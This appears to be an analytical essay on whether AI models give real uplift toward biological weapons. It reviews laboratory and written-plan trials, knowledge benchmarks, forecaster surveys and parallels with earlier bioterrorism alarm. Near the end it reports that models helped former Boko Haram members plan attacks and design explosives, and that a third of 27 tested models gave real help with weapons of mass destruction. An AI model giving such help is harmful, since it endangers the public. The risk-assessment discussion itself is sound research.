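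Mid-2025 models probably fell short of that threshold. The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since the researchers supplied the materials and let participants do the tasks separately. It was harder in others, since participants could not study at home and had only eight weeks, when a determined person could spend much longer. Forty percent of those with AI also never showed it a picture of their work.

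A later study of the participants' chat records, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), changed the explanation for the result and found that the models had often given bad advice. It looked at one task that began with choosing materials and a method, which people could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials and that most had then failed in the lab work. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

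So poor manual skill was not the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That is plausible, but 12 out of 29 may overstate the beginners' ability, because those who chose correctly were perhaps also the more careful workers. SecureBio also has an interest in further tests, since it tests models for developers.

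### Written plans, quizzes and newer models

Most other trials have graded what people write rather than what they can do in a laboratory. The two trials from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the models they used. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) summarizes both, along with a 2026 study of beginners doing biology tasks on a computer. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, attributes that study to the research division of Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Anthropic reported its own trials in the safety documents for its models.

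| Trial | Who took part | What they did | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 biologists and students | Answered questions about creating biological threats | Slightly better, possibly by chance |
| RAND, 2024 | Teams posing as attackers | Wrote attack plans | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Biologists with doctorates | Wrote plans for a virology task | About twice the score |
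| Anthropic, 2026 | Biologists with doctorates | Wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario | 0.64 against 0.37 out of 1; no plan fully workable |
| Scale AI, 2026 | Beginners | Eight sets of computer tasks | About four times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 beginners | Worked in a laboratory | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks |

AI models helped participants much more in the newer written trials than in the 2024 ones, probably because the models had improved, though the participants and tasks also differed. Anthropic and OpenAI ran and graded their own trials, but Anthropic's results are easier to believe than reassuring ones would be, because they were unwelcome. A better written plan doesn't show that someone could build a working weapon, and the only large laboratory trial found no comparable gain.

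Knowledge tests involve people only for comparison, if at all. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Hindustan Times reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on the portions they took. Beginners with AI scored 28 percent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent on their own. The beginners may have used older models, but they also seem to have missed much of what the AI could offer by asking the wrong questions or rejecting good answers.

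A high score shows that a model can answer an expert's question, but the people in the laboratory trial often did not know what to ask or when an answer was wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong."

Tests of 2026 models give mixed results. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models match or beat experts at tasks that combine biology with software. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models the records from 20 real research projects and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. Each model had only one try, and the criteria rewarded agreeing with the original laboratory's choice, which may not have been the only good one. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced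 a test of how well models interpret raw laboratory data.

None of these tests measures whether a 2026 model helps a beginner in a laboratory, and by November 2026 nobody appears to have published a trial that does. The closest results come from AI systems that plan or improve experiments themselves. Scientists in Shanghai built a laboratory in which AI agents plan experiments and operate the instruments, which could eventually reduce the need for practical skill. But people set it up, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that the laboratory does not show that beginners can do dangerous work. OpenAI had GPT-5, a 2025 model, improve a routine laboratory method in a test it built with Red Queen Bio, the defense company. Because OpenAI has invested in Red Queen Bio, the test is a poor source of independent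 evidence about either company's claims.

### What the forecasters got wrong

Before Active Site published its results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts of how many beginners would complete the core tasks.

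| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group expected AI to help more than it did. The virologists' largest mistake was overestimating what beginners could do without AI, by a factor of more than four. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain. But people who have practiced a skill for years may forget how hard it was to learn, which is a reason for caution when experts call dangerous work easy.

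The institute also asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Among those who answered both surveys, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they learned the trial's result, though most did not lower their estimates. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers by then, so some of the agreement may be imitation.

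The forecasters would raise their estimates if a future trial found a larger effect. If 25 percent of beginners succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, a fivefold uplift, the median forecaster would put the chance of an outbreak at 0.7 percent, roughly double the original estimate. The estimate rises less than the uplift presumably because building a virus is only one of an attacker's difficulties. The forecasters do not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 percent in 2030. These forecasts can be tested, and Rodriguez and colleagues give a reason to think they may be too low.

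### Where the two debates are alike

Still, nobody has a usable base rate. In the first survey, the middle half of the outbreak estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Righetti's model for GovAI shows why. One of its inputs is the share of capable people who would try to build a virus in a given year, which no laboratory trial can measure. He puts it at about three in ten million for biologists with doctorates. If the true rates of attempts were a tenth of his estimates, the risk would also be a tenth as large.

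People also still reason from the worst case. Developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a model would help a beginner, but that doesn't show how likely an attack is. Advocates of biodefense similarly based their case on the country's vulnerability. Lentzos and colleagues noted that exercises still tend to use extreme scenarios, from Dark Winter in 2001 to a 2021 exercise about an engineered mpox virus.

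Focusing on one worst case can also hide other dangers. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes two specialists, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that AI companies concentrate on a lone attacker with a pandemic virus and neglect states, organized terrorists and chemical weapons. In 1999, a federal commission made a similar complaint about terrorism analysts.

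The dispute over tacit knowledge has returned almost unchanged. Olvera concludes in *Tacit Knowledge* that AI can give only limited help for now. Writing for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) counter in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to causing harm requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard.

The trial's results partly support each side. More than half of the beginners without AI learned to keep cells growing, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But hardly anyone in either group completed all three core tasks. Beginners can apparently learn one laboratory skill in a few weeks, but few can learn several in that time. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone work teaches things that text does not.

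Conflicts of interest are as hard to avoid now as they were after 2001, and skeptics can have them as well as those who warn of the danger. The State Department sponsored the skeptical article by Lentzos and colleagues, which recommended the kind of international assessment that diplomats organize. This is a weaker tie than a seat on a drug company's board, but readers should know about it.

### Where they differ

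The clearest difference is that researchers can run experiments on how much AI helps. Hong and colleagues published their design, counts and analysis code, whereas O'Toole had cited a secret Pentagon project. Forecasters learned within months that they had been too pessimistic, while the experts in Lugar's 2005 survey had to wait up to ten years to check their forecasts.

But an experiment can cover only part of the danger. No ethical trial would have people make or release a real weapon, and Righetti warned in a piece published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, that his trial directly addressed only one threat, a beginner learning laboratory work. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be much harder. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns that danger, and Graham and Talent had it in mind when they worried about biologists becoming terrorists.

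The second difference is that AI developers make the thing they warn about. Emergent could not make anthrax less dangerous, but Anthropic can restrict a model or decline to release it. Outsiders can therefore compare what a developer says with what it does. But they also depend on the developer for evidence, because only it can give researchers a version of its latest closed model without safeguards. The contrast with biodefense is weaker if the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefense researcher, mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, because the threat would then have come from within biodefense itself.

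Finally, evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. According to METR, companies launched four new leading models while the 2025 trial was running, so the trial measured help from models that developers had already improved on by the time the results appeared. By contrast, Aum's failure in the early 1990s is still useful evidence about how badly a rich but careless group can do.

When a negative result no longer applies to current models, the question is open again. The old result is not evidence of danger, although people who expect AI to be dangerous can always say that the next model will be the one. Leitenberg had the same difficulty with forecasts of what terrorists would be able to do in several years. The remedy is to repeat the trial and record predictions beforehand. METR's article proposes about two trials a year and puts the cost of the first at $1.9 million. At that price, two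 would cost $3.8 million, or about 4 percent of BioWatch's annual cost in 2015. The shortage is in people who can run the trials, since the first occupied a team of four for more than a year.

### Whether it matters that industry raised the alarm

Peter Bergen, a terrorism analyst, accepts that officials exaggerated the danger after 2001 but thinks the current warnings are different. In a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, he writes that over a quarter century terrorists managed only crude chemical weapons, but he expects AI and synthetic biology to give them a likely route to making pathogens. He calls this a "dystopian reality rather than politicized hype" because the warnings come from leaders of the AI industry and not politicians.

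Whether politicians raised the alarm is a poor test of the comparison. Many of the earlier warnings came from others, such as Henderson, Alibek and Emergent, and politicians have also taken up the AI warnings. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, gave one in 2023, and President Biden ordered a study of the danger the same year. How much the alarm hurts the industry is a better guide.

Bergen also cites Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said that some models now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. Some models do outperform them on knowledge tests, but those tests had also made experts expect too much of AI in the laboratory. Bergen has stronger evidence from former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, who told a researcher that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and from a test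 of 27 models. The testers asked the models about weapons of mass destruction and judged that a third gave real help with making such a weapon or planning an attack. However, the Boko Haram members had not worked on biological weapons, and no one tested the models' advice in a laboratory.

Mauroni thinks the warnings about AI repeat the earlier overreaction to bioterrorism. He recommends Leitenberg's 2005 monograph as still relevant and asks which existing terrorist group wants a biological weapon. He thinks a disturbed loner would buy a gun instead. Lentzos and colleagues were more measured, judging in 2024 that AI as it then existed was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons over the next few years. They wanted structured assessments instead of hype or dismissal. No such increase is publicly known two years later, but few people would have expected one so soon. Their description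 of chatbots as sources of information that anyone could find online is less accurate now that the models have improved so much.

Mauroni makes his best argument with Leitenberg's list of an attacker's tasks. He grants that an AI model without safeguards could help with handling, growing and storing an organism, but thinks it would do little for obtaining a suitable one or spreading it. The earlier five-step example shows what this concession implies if AI made those three steps certain:

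Without AI: 0.5^5 ≈ 3%

With AI: 0.5^2 = 25%

The attacker's chance of success rises eightfold even though AI doesn't help with the two steps Mauroni considers hardest. If each of those steps had only a 1 percent chance of success, AI would still raise the overall chance eightfold, but only from about 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 10,000. His argument is therefore a good reason to think the danger is small, but a much weaker reason to think AI could not increase it.
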